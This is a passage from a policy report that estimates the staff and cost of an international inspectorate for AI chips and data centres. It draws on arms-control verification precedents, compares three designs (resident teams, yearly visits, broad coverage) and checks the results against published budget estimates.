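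The inspectorate would need to watch far fewer factories than data centres. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the large majority of AI chips but mostly do not make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the chips for the American companies, and SMIC makes many of Huawei's. Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips use. If each of these six manufacturers had two to five relevant campuses, the inspectorate would have 12 to 30 to cover (own assumption and arithmetic). Plants where other companies assemble chips and memory into working units would add to that.

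### Counting chips like missiles

Counting chips at a declared data centre is the task most like an INF inventory inspection. The chips are at a known address, the owner can list them, and inspectors can check the list against what is there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists physical counts as one way to confirm where chips are.

Because inspectors can sample, they would need nearly the same number of checks at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with a million. If 1 per cent of a site's declared chips are missing, checking 299 randomly chosen positions gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance (own arithmetic). Serial numbers would help with this sampling, as they did under New START.

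Checking a sample of the listed chips can reveal that some are missing, but to find unlisted chips, inspectors would have to search the building, as the INF teams searched bases. The comparison with missiles is weaker here because an SS-20 needed a special launcher to move it, whereas a few people can load AI chips into a van in the hours between the naming of a site and the inspectors' arrival. Inspectors also could not confirm what is inside a chip from its casing alone.

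Declarations would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Prometheus data centre rose from 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 760,000 by the end of May 2026, a roughly eightfold increase. The INF parties updated their data every six months, while their forces were shrinking. A compute treaty would need updates every month or so, or whenever an operator installed more than an agreed number of chips.

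Data centre owners also have commercial secrets to protect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. To address this concern, it proposes starting with trial inspections of only the largest clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, a few big cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the inspectorate could negotiate access rules with a small number of firms, though those firms would also be well placed to resist.

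### Watching the factories

Every chip leaves its factory once, so resident inspectors at the gate could in principle count them all. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile stage, but even the smallest vehicle leaving a chip plant could carry AI chips. The same plant may also make processors for phones and cars. There would also be far more items to count. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU chips for a single customer, Google, in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 9,000 a day (own arithmetic).

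Chips also pass through several plants, often in different countries, before they are finished. An inspectorate would probably do better to register each chip where it is assembled with its memory, and then check that it reaches a declared data centre. For chips already sold, it would need a baseline count, as the first American inspectors did in 1988, but of millions of chips that have changed hands and crossed borders, some of them illegally.

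Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. A range this wide suggests that any baseline would be imprecise. These chips got past American export controls, which already require some sellers to know their customers.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

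*Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* separates two questions about undeclared computing: whether known data centres account for all their use, and whether anyone has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Hidden sites are comparable to secret nuclear tests, and finding them would need something like the CTBTO's network and analysts.

Epoch AI's work is the closest thing to a working system. It finds candidate sites through company announcements, news, databases and social media, then studies satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. It can use the visible cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers need, and it expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

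Searchers would have more time than the CTBTO, because a nuclear test is over in a moment, while a data centre stands for years and satellites can photograph it repeatedly. But a data centre gives off no signal as distinctive as radioactive xenon. Its heat and power use look much like those of other industry, and the smaller it is, the more places it could be. At the chip-to-power ratios of the two largest sites, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would need about 560 to 840 megawatts. Split into 20-megawatt sites, they would fill 28 to 42 buildings (own arithmetic), each well below the size that Epoch AI finds reliably.

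Epoch AI's methods would also work less well against concealment than its record suggests, because most of the sites in that record belong to companies that announce them and apply for permits. North Korea's announced nuclear tests were a similarly easy trial of the CTBTO's network. To find concealed sites, an inspectorate would need intelligence from governments or the right to conduct challenge inspections, and probably both.

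### Methods that work now and methods that do not

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, and cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no technological obstacle to regular visits to data centres. But it notes that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a scheme for auditing AI companies by Brundage and colleagues, who consider the scheme's highest level not yet feasible. That level adds hardware checks, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring against deception.

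The gap between the two is mostly about use. Inspectors can count chips today, but they have no proven way to confirm what the chips computed. Several methods might eventually do it:

- Security features in the chips could keep logs of their activity for confidential analysis. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in 2023, in which chips saved occasional snapshots of the model in training.
- Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could record their power use.
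- Inspectors could run part of a declared computation again and compare the results.

Chip logs could ultimately give the smallest margin of error, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but they depend on trusting the chip, which the inspected country or its rival may have designed. External devices avoid that problem, but someone has to install, guard and repair them. CargoScan, a single machine at one gate at Votkinsk, took almost 21 months to start work.

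*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would require its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. If the treaty's technical body could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices would confirm that they stayed off. Checking that chips are off is easier than checking what they are computing, since an idle building uses little power, but the owner loses the use of very expensive equipment. The draft also suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that they could run finished models but not train large new ones.

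Some researchers think the arms-control comparison has limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors told SS-20 and SS-25 missiles apart by physical measurement, and argues that no equivalent test can show whether an AI system is dangerous. This is a serious objection to a treaty on what models may do. It is a weaker objection to limits on chips or clusters, which inspectors could enforce without knowing anything about the models. For a cap on training runs, the strength of the objection is somewhere in between.

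The proposals are mostly about methods, so the number of inspectors has to come from the size of the tasks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The nearest existing practice began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

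The resident inspectors at Votkinsk had to stay outside the plant, whereas an embedded evaluator can watch training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A cap on training runs would require that kind of access. But these evaluators look for dangerous behaviour and poor safeguards, and nobody has asked them to count chips. They also have no right of entry under any treaty, and the companies still largely decide what outsiders may see.

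Another difference is that the government that wanted the findings paid OSIA's inspectors, while Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

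Governments have so far left the matter to the companies. On 29 September, Donald Trump presented an accord at the White House in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release. Neither plan gives one country the right to inspect another's data centres.

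Even voluntary outside evaluation has caused friction. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI, which was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors, disputes this.

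## An estimate of the inspectors and money needed

The size of an inspectorate depends on how many places it covers, how many people it sends and how long they stay. Three short formulas turn those numbers into staff and money:

Field staff = (S × V × T × D) ÷ W + P × R

Total staff = field staff ÷ q

Yearly cost = total staff × h + K × k + C

Field staff are the people who visit sites or are permanently stationed beside them. The total also includes analysts, lawyers, managers and support staff. Costs are in 2025 dollars.

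| Symbol | Meaning | Value used | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Declared sites open to visits | 500 | 460–1,000 | Epoch AI's list plus estimated smaller sites |
| V | Visits per site a year | 1 | 0.5–1.5 | New START; OSIA in 1989 |
| T | Inspectors per team | 5 | 2–10 | New START's permanent core; IAEA; INF |
| D | Days per inspector per mission, with preparation and travel | 10 | 6–14 | INF; Congressional Budget Office |
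| W | Days a year an inspector can spend on missions | 110 | 55–170 | New START; one INF linguist |
| P | Sites with a resident team | 34 data centres or 20 chip plants | 11–43 or 12–30 | Epoch AI's site estimates; six chip makers |
| R | Staff per resident team | 30 | 20–60 | Votkinsk |
| q | Share of staff who do fieldwork | 0.5 | 0.42–0.67 | CTBTO |
| h | Yearly cost per staff member | $550,000 | $450,000–650,000 | OSIA and CTBTO |
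| K | Sites with sensors | 500 | 460–1,000 | Same as S |
| k | Yearly running cost of one site's sensors | $280,000 | $185,000–370,000 | CTBTO stations |
| C | Yearly capital: K × price of one site's sensors ÷ years they last | $1.65 million, 5 years | $1.4–1.9 million, 5–20 years | CTBTO stations |

The value of W is a compromise. New START's 25 permanent team members would each have spent about 108 days a year on missions if both sides had used their full quotas, or 54 if the members borrowed for each trip are counted too. Lieutenant McKenna did 34 INF inspections in two years, which is 170 days a year at ten days each. IAEA inspectors seem to travel much less, about 40 days a year each, or 18 if the agency has about 800 inspectors, the number in APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (own arithmetic throughout). Those figures leave out preparation, so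 the formula does not use them.

The cost per person is supported by a separate estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of what the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would need. It assumed a salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 with the agency's own running costs, and added allowances for overhead, contracts and computing. The total is about $450,000 a person (own arithmetic), which is at the bottom of the range in the table and doesn't include missions abroad.

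The sensor price is the weakest input. Nobody has installed verification equipment across hundreds of data centres, so the estimate uses the price of CTBTO monitoring stations instead. The CTBTO's spending per person already includes its stations, so the formula counts some equipment twice when it adds sensors.

The staffing formulas can be checked against OSIA's record for fiscal 1989. Assuming 100 person-days for each American inspection, 50 for each Soviet visit and 30 residents at Votkinsk, they give a staff of about 400 to 430 (own arithmetic). Planners in 1987 had expected to need up to 400, but OSIA had about 200 because it borrowed many of its inspectors. The formulas probably overstate the payroll of an inspectorate that can borrow people on that scale.

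### Resident teams at 34 data centres

By Epoch AI's estimates, about 34 listed data centres will exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If each gets a resident team of 30, twenty of them, living nearby, can keep four positions filled day and night. The other ten can handle interpreting, technical work and relief.

- Field staff: 34 × 30 = 1,020
- Total staff: 1,020 ÷ 0.5 = 2,040
- Yearly cost: 2,040 × $550,000 = $1.12 billion

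That is $33 million per site. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the post at Votkinsk at $10 million to $20 million a year, or $25 million to $49 million in 2025 dollars (own arithmetic). The two estimates agree fairly well. The headquarters share may be too large, since about ten people at home supported the Votkinsk team.

Starting up would cost about $730 million. Of that, $561 million would cover the full staff for half a year, because GAO advises hiring up to six months early. Equipping the posts would cost another $167 million, at about $4.9 million each in today's money, the Congressional Budget Office's lowest estimate for a Soviet plant (own arithmetic). Recruiting could take longer than raising the money. OSIA grew fastest in 1991, when it added 276 people, and at that pace the inspectorate would need more than seven years to reach full strength.

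A resident team would make most sense if a treaty limited what the chips compute, in which case some of its members would have to understand AI training. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. If a tenth of the 2,040 staff had to be paid at the engineers' rate instead of $130,000, the yearly cost would rise by between $75 million and $585 million (own arithmetic). The low end is tolerable, but the high end would raise the cost by half, and member states that have frozen the CTBTO's budget would be unlikely to pay it.

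An inspectorate could employ fewer engineers by keeping them at headquarters, where each could examine data from many sites, and by borrowing others from governments. It would also have to let experienced engineers stay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment for a loss of experienced people.

### Yearly visits to 500 declared sites

Counting chips takes far fewer people.

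- Field staff: 500 × 1 × 5 × 10 = 25,000 person-days, and 25,000 ÷ 110 = 227
- Total staff: 227 ÷ 0.5 = 455
- Yearly cost: 455 × $550,000 = $250 million

Each visit costs $500,000, the top of the range for an INF mission, even though the team is half the size. That cost includes a full share of the cost of headquarters and of the inspectors' time between trips.

Five people can do the counting because they need to check only a sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapts a formula by Yonadav Shavit for the number of chips to examine each year: ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N), where p is the chance of catching a violation, M is the number of chips a violation would need and N is the number in use. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a diversion of 10,000 to 100,000 chips among 2.5 billion.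 That stock was a deliberate and large overestimate. With 32 million H100-equivalents, counting each as one chip, they would have to examine between about 740 and 7,400 a year, or no more than 15 per site (own arithmetic).

A stricter rule would be to check 299 chips at every site, which would probably reveal a 1 per cent shortfall. That makes about 150,000 checks a year, slightly fewer than the 165,000 seals and other items that the 2023 paper's figures imply for the IAEA. If each chip takes five minutes, which is my assumption, two pairs of inspectors could finish a site in about a day and a half. They would spend the rest of the visit searching rooms that supposedly hold no chips and watching the exits, because the operator could move chips during the count.

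The first round would need 417 inspectors working every day, 190 more than the permanent field staff, if the inspectorate sent ten-person teams to the unfamiliar sites and had START's 120 days to reach all 500. Borrowing those 190 for ten months, including six months of training, would cost about $87 million. Paying the permanent staff half a year early would bring the start-up cost to about $210 million (this report's assumptions and arithmetic).

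The preparation could easily take longer than six months. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), people with the expertise to inspect data centres and chip plants already exist, but nobody has decided what standards they should apply. The IAEA's model inspection agreement came 13 years after the agency was founded (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

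A more basic objection is that chips are easy to move. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) reports an estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Yearly visits would miss a chip that left a site after one count and came back before the next.

Shorter notice would help, but inspectors might then need chartered aircraft. At $382,000 a mission, the price of the lease that the INF planners rejected, 500 visits a year would add $191 million (own arithmetic). Checking locations remotely is probably cheaper. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American policy institute IAPS, describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server, which sets an upper bound on the distance between them. An odd result could trigger a video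 check or a visit. The method does little for chips in transit or in a warehouse, which are not yet switched on, so it can supplement a count of declared chips but not replace it.

The formula leaves out the host's costs. The 2023 paper assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. On that assumption, a site with 100,000 chips would lose less than 0.1 per cent of its yearly computing to 299 checks (own arithmetic). Shutting the whole site would cost the owner much more. A Carnegie Endowment model (2026) puts the cost of delaying a 100-megawatt American data centre by a year at more than $500 million over the centre's life. Spread evenly over the year, that is about $1.4 million for each lost day, nearly three times what the inspectorate would spend on the visit (own arithmetic). Inspection rules that let the chips keep running would therefore save owners more than a smaller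 team would save the inspectorate.

### Broad coverage

This version keeps the yearly visits and adds resident teams at 20 chip plants, sensors at all 500 declared sites and 40 inspectors in reserve for challenge inspections. The sensors replace resident teams at data centres. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties and found that inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. They recommend a similar order of priority, with constant monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and visits as a backstop, but give no budget.

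- Field staff: 227 for visits + 20 × 30 = 600 at chip plants + 40 in reserve = 867
- Total staff: 867 ÷ 0.5 = 1,735
- Staff cost: 1,735 × $550,000 = $954 million
- Sensors: 500 × $280,000 = $140 million to run and 500 × $1.65 million ÷ 5 = $165 million to replace
- Yearly cost: $1.26 billion

Start-up would cost about $1.5 billion, including $825 million for the first set of sensors. The rest would cover half a year's staff costs, the extra inspectors for the first round, and equipment for the chip plants (own arithmetic).

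The chip-plant teams account for more than half of the yearly cost, so they would need to do more than watch thousands of small items pass through a gate. The 2023 paper suggests instruments on the chip-making machines, checks on the plant's purchases of materials, and searches for undeclared machines. It also notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern plants. If every plant needed its own team, up to 80 teams would cost as much as $2.6 billion a year (own arithmetic). The estimate therefore depends on grouping plants by campus or monitoring only those that make AI chips and their memory.

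Sensors at data centres could show whether chips are training a model or running one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could learn to tell these apart from power use and traffic between chips in under two years. Confirming exactly what the chips computed is harder. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would combine network taps with repeated computation on computers that each side trusts. Enough chips to repeat 0.1 per cent of the world's AI computing would cost about $1 billion, at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Spread over five years, that adds $200 million a year (own assumptions and arithmetic).

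AI hardware also changes faster than the CTBTO's seismometers do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 largely still work, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. The estimate already assumes that sensors last five years, compared with the 20 that the CTBTO plans for. If they lasted only two years, the yearly cost would rise by $248 million to about $1.5 billion (own arithmetic). Sensors that attach to the power supply or network cables should go out of date more slowly than anything built into a particular chip.

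### Hidden sites and the size of the reserve

None of this would find an undeclared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats national intelligence as a separate layer of verification and notes that third parties find intelligence results hard to check. An inspectorate could buy commercial satellite images, as the IAEA does, but not the intercepted messages and informants that governments use. Based on the Congressional Budget Office's 1990 guess at the price, one photographic satellite would cost as much as 2.5 to 3.5 years of the broad-coverage budget (own arithmetic).

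Member states would have to share what they know, and the treaty should protect their right to collect that information. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with such monitoring, all in treaties between two countries, so including one in a treaty with many members would be new. They also propose letting unusual computing data trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

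The reserve of 40 people is based on the size of a CTBTO inspection team. Each further 40 would cost $44 million a year (own arithmetic), and no formula can determine how many are enough. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, when American and Soviet negotiators argued over how many test-ban inspections to allow, each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt its government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

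### What moves the result most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values used above. Costs are in millions of dollars a year and are this report's own calculations.

| Input and range | Resident teams (1,122) | Yearly visits (250) | Broad coverage (1,259) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres with resident teams, 11–43 | 363–1,419 | n/a | n/a |
| Chip plants with resident teams, 12–30 | n/a | n/a | 995–1,589 |
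| Staff per resident team, 20–60 | 748–2,244 | n/a | 1,039–1,919 |
| Declared sites, 460–1,000 | n/a | 230–500 | 1,215–1,814 |
| Visits per site, 0.5–1.5 | n/a | 125–375 | 1,134–1,384 |
| Team size, 2–10 | n/a | 100–500 | 1,109–1,509 |
| Days per mission, 6–14 | n/a | 150–350 | 1,159–1,359 |
| Mission days per inspector, 170–55 | n/a | 162–500 | 1,171–1,509 |
| Share of staff in fieldwork, 0.67–0.42 | 837–1,336 | 187–298 | 1,017–1,441 |
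| Cost per head, $450,000–650,000 | 918–1,326 | 205–295 | 1,086–1,432 |
| Sensors per site, $255,000–750,000 | n/a | n/a | 1,082–1,329 |

Team size affects the estimate most, both for inspectors who live on site and for yearly visits. For yearly visits, the next largest factors are the number of sites and how often each inspector can travel. Cost per head takes the most work to establish but affects the results much less.

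The inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction all at once. If their errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors (taken on logarithms where the inputs multiply). Leaving out the numbers of sites, plants and visits, which negotiators would choose, the ranges are:

| | Resident teams | Yearly visits | Broad coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 2,040 | 455 | 1,735 |
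| Yearly cost | $1.12 billion | $250 million | $1.26 billion |
| Likely range | $0.65–2.3 billion | $75–725 million | $0.8–2.1 billion |
| Start-up cost | $730 million | $210 million | $1.5 billion |
| Extra inspectors for the first round | none | 190 | 190 |
| Years to hire at OSIA's fastest pace | 7.4 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

The negotiators' choice of threshold could matter more than any of this. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires approval for a training run. If the cluster limit left 5,000 sites to visit once a year, the visits alone would cost $2.5 billion (own assumptions and arithmetic). Partly to avoid this, the draft would move chips into fewer places,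 and their owners would pay for the move.

### Published estimates

The main published budget range is $50 million to $500 million a year, which *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimates for a body that enforces standards as the IAEA does. The $250 million estimate for yearly visits falls within this range, but the versions with resident teams cost more than twice its upper limit. Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations and based the range on their spending, not on a list of tasks. Few of them keep people at one site around the clock.

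The IAEA shows how the low end might be possible. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a brief from a Vienna research centre, lists the shares of the regular budget that go to the agency's other programmes, leaving 39 per cent for safeguards (own subtraction). That share of the IAEA's 2024 regular budget of €432.6 million would be about $186 million at $1.10 per euro, for nearly 3,000 visits. If compute inspectors needed only ten person-days a visit, two people for five days each, the 500 visits would cost $50 million (own arithmetic). Ten person-days is plausible for a return to a site with seals and cameras in place, but not for a first search. Even the IAEA may need ten inspectors for one to two weeks to check the full inventory of a large plant, according to an agency publication quoted in the 2023 paper.

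The 2023 paper compared workloads rather than budgets. It estimated that inspecting AI chips would probably cost less than ten times as much as the IAEA's inspections, but describes its calculations as extremely rough. All three versions here fall within that limit, costing between 1.3 and 6.8 times the safeguards budget (own arithmetic).

National bodies are smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI now has about $15 million and would need $84 million to do its whole job, but CAISI tests models and inspects no sites. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to cover all controlled products, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. The yearly-visits inspectorate would have three-quarters as many people as the bureau for AI chips alone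 (own arithmetic). IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* concludes that the bureau probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips, and suggests paying private auditors to make random visits instead.

### Refusal, unpaid bills and the size of the industry

A larger budget cannot make a country admit inspectors. An article on Lawfare, a US legal site, argues that plans for an "IAEA for AI" must account for the trouble the IAEA and OPCW had in Iran, Syria and Russia. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* would have inspectors check that chips are not disappearing from the largest data centres and that nobody is carrying a model out on a thumb drive. That requires almost every party to trust that the inspectors are neutral. A treaty can still discourage refusal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a lack of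 cooperation as a breach in itself, so that the inspectorate would not have to prove what the host was hiding. Keeping all its staff through a six-year halt in inspections, about as long as New START's, would cost the yearly-visits inspectorate up to $1.5 billion (own arithmetic).

The same few governments could also stop paying. The United States and China account for 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly paid late, according to APLN. At the same share, they would owe $112 million of a $250 million budget (own arithmetic). Donations could not fill that gap if the inspectorate copied the IAEA, which does not use them for inspectors' salaries, according to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*. Curl prefers to bill members according to what each has at stake, as the International Maritime Organization does by basing fees on the size of a country's merchant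 fleet. If bills followed each country's share of AI chips, the United States would owe about 72 per cent, or $180 million (own arithmetic), so some cap would be necessary. Curl also suggests audit fees, which might raise $10 million a year from about 45 companies, or 4 per cent of the cost of yearly visits.

The industry could afford far more than that. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres. Yearly visits would cost 0.03 per cent of that sum, resident teams 0.15 per cent and broad coverage 0.17 per cent. If only half the spending were on AI, these shares would double but stay below 0.4 per cent (own arithmetic). By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, a year of visits to all 500 sites would cost about as much as a six-month delay to one 100-megawatt data centre.
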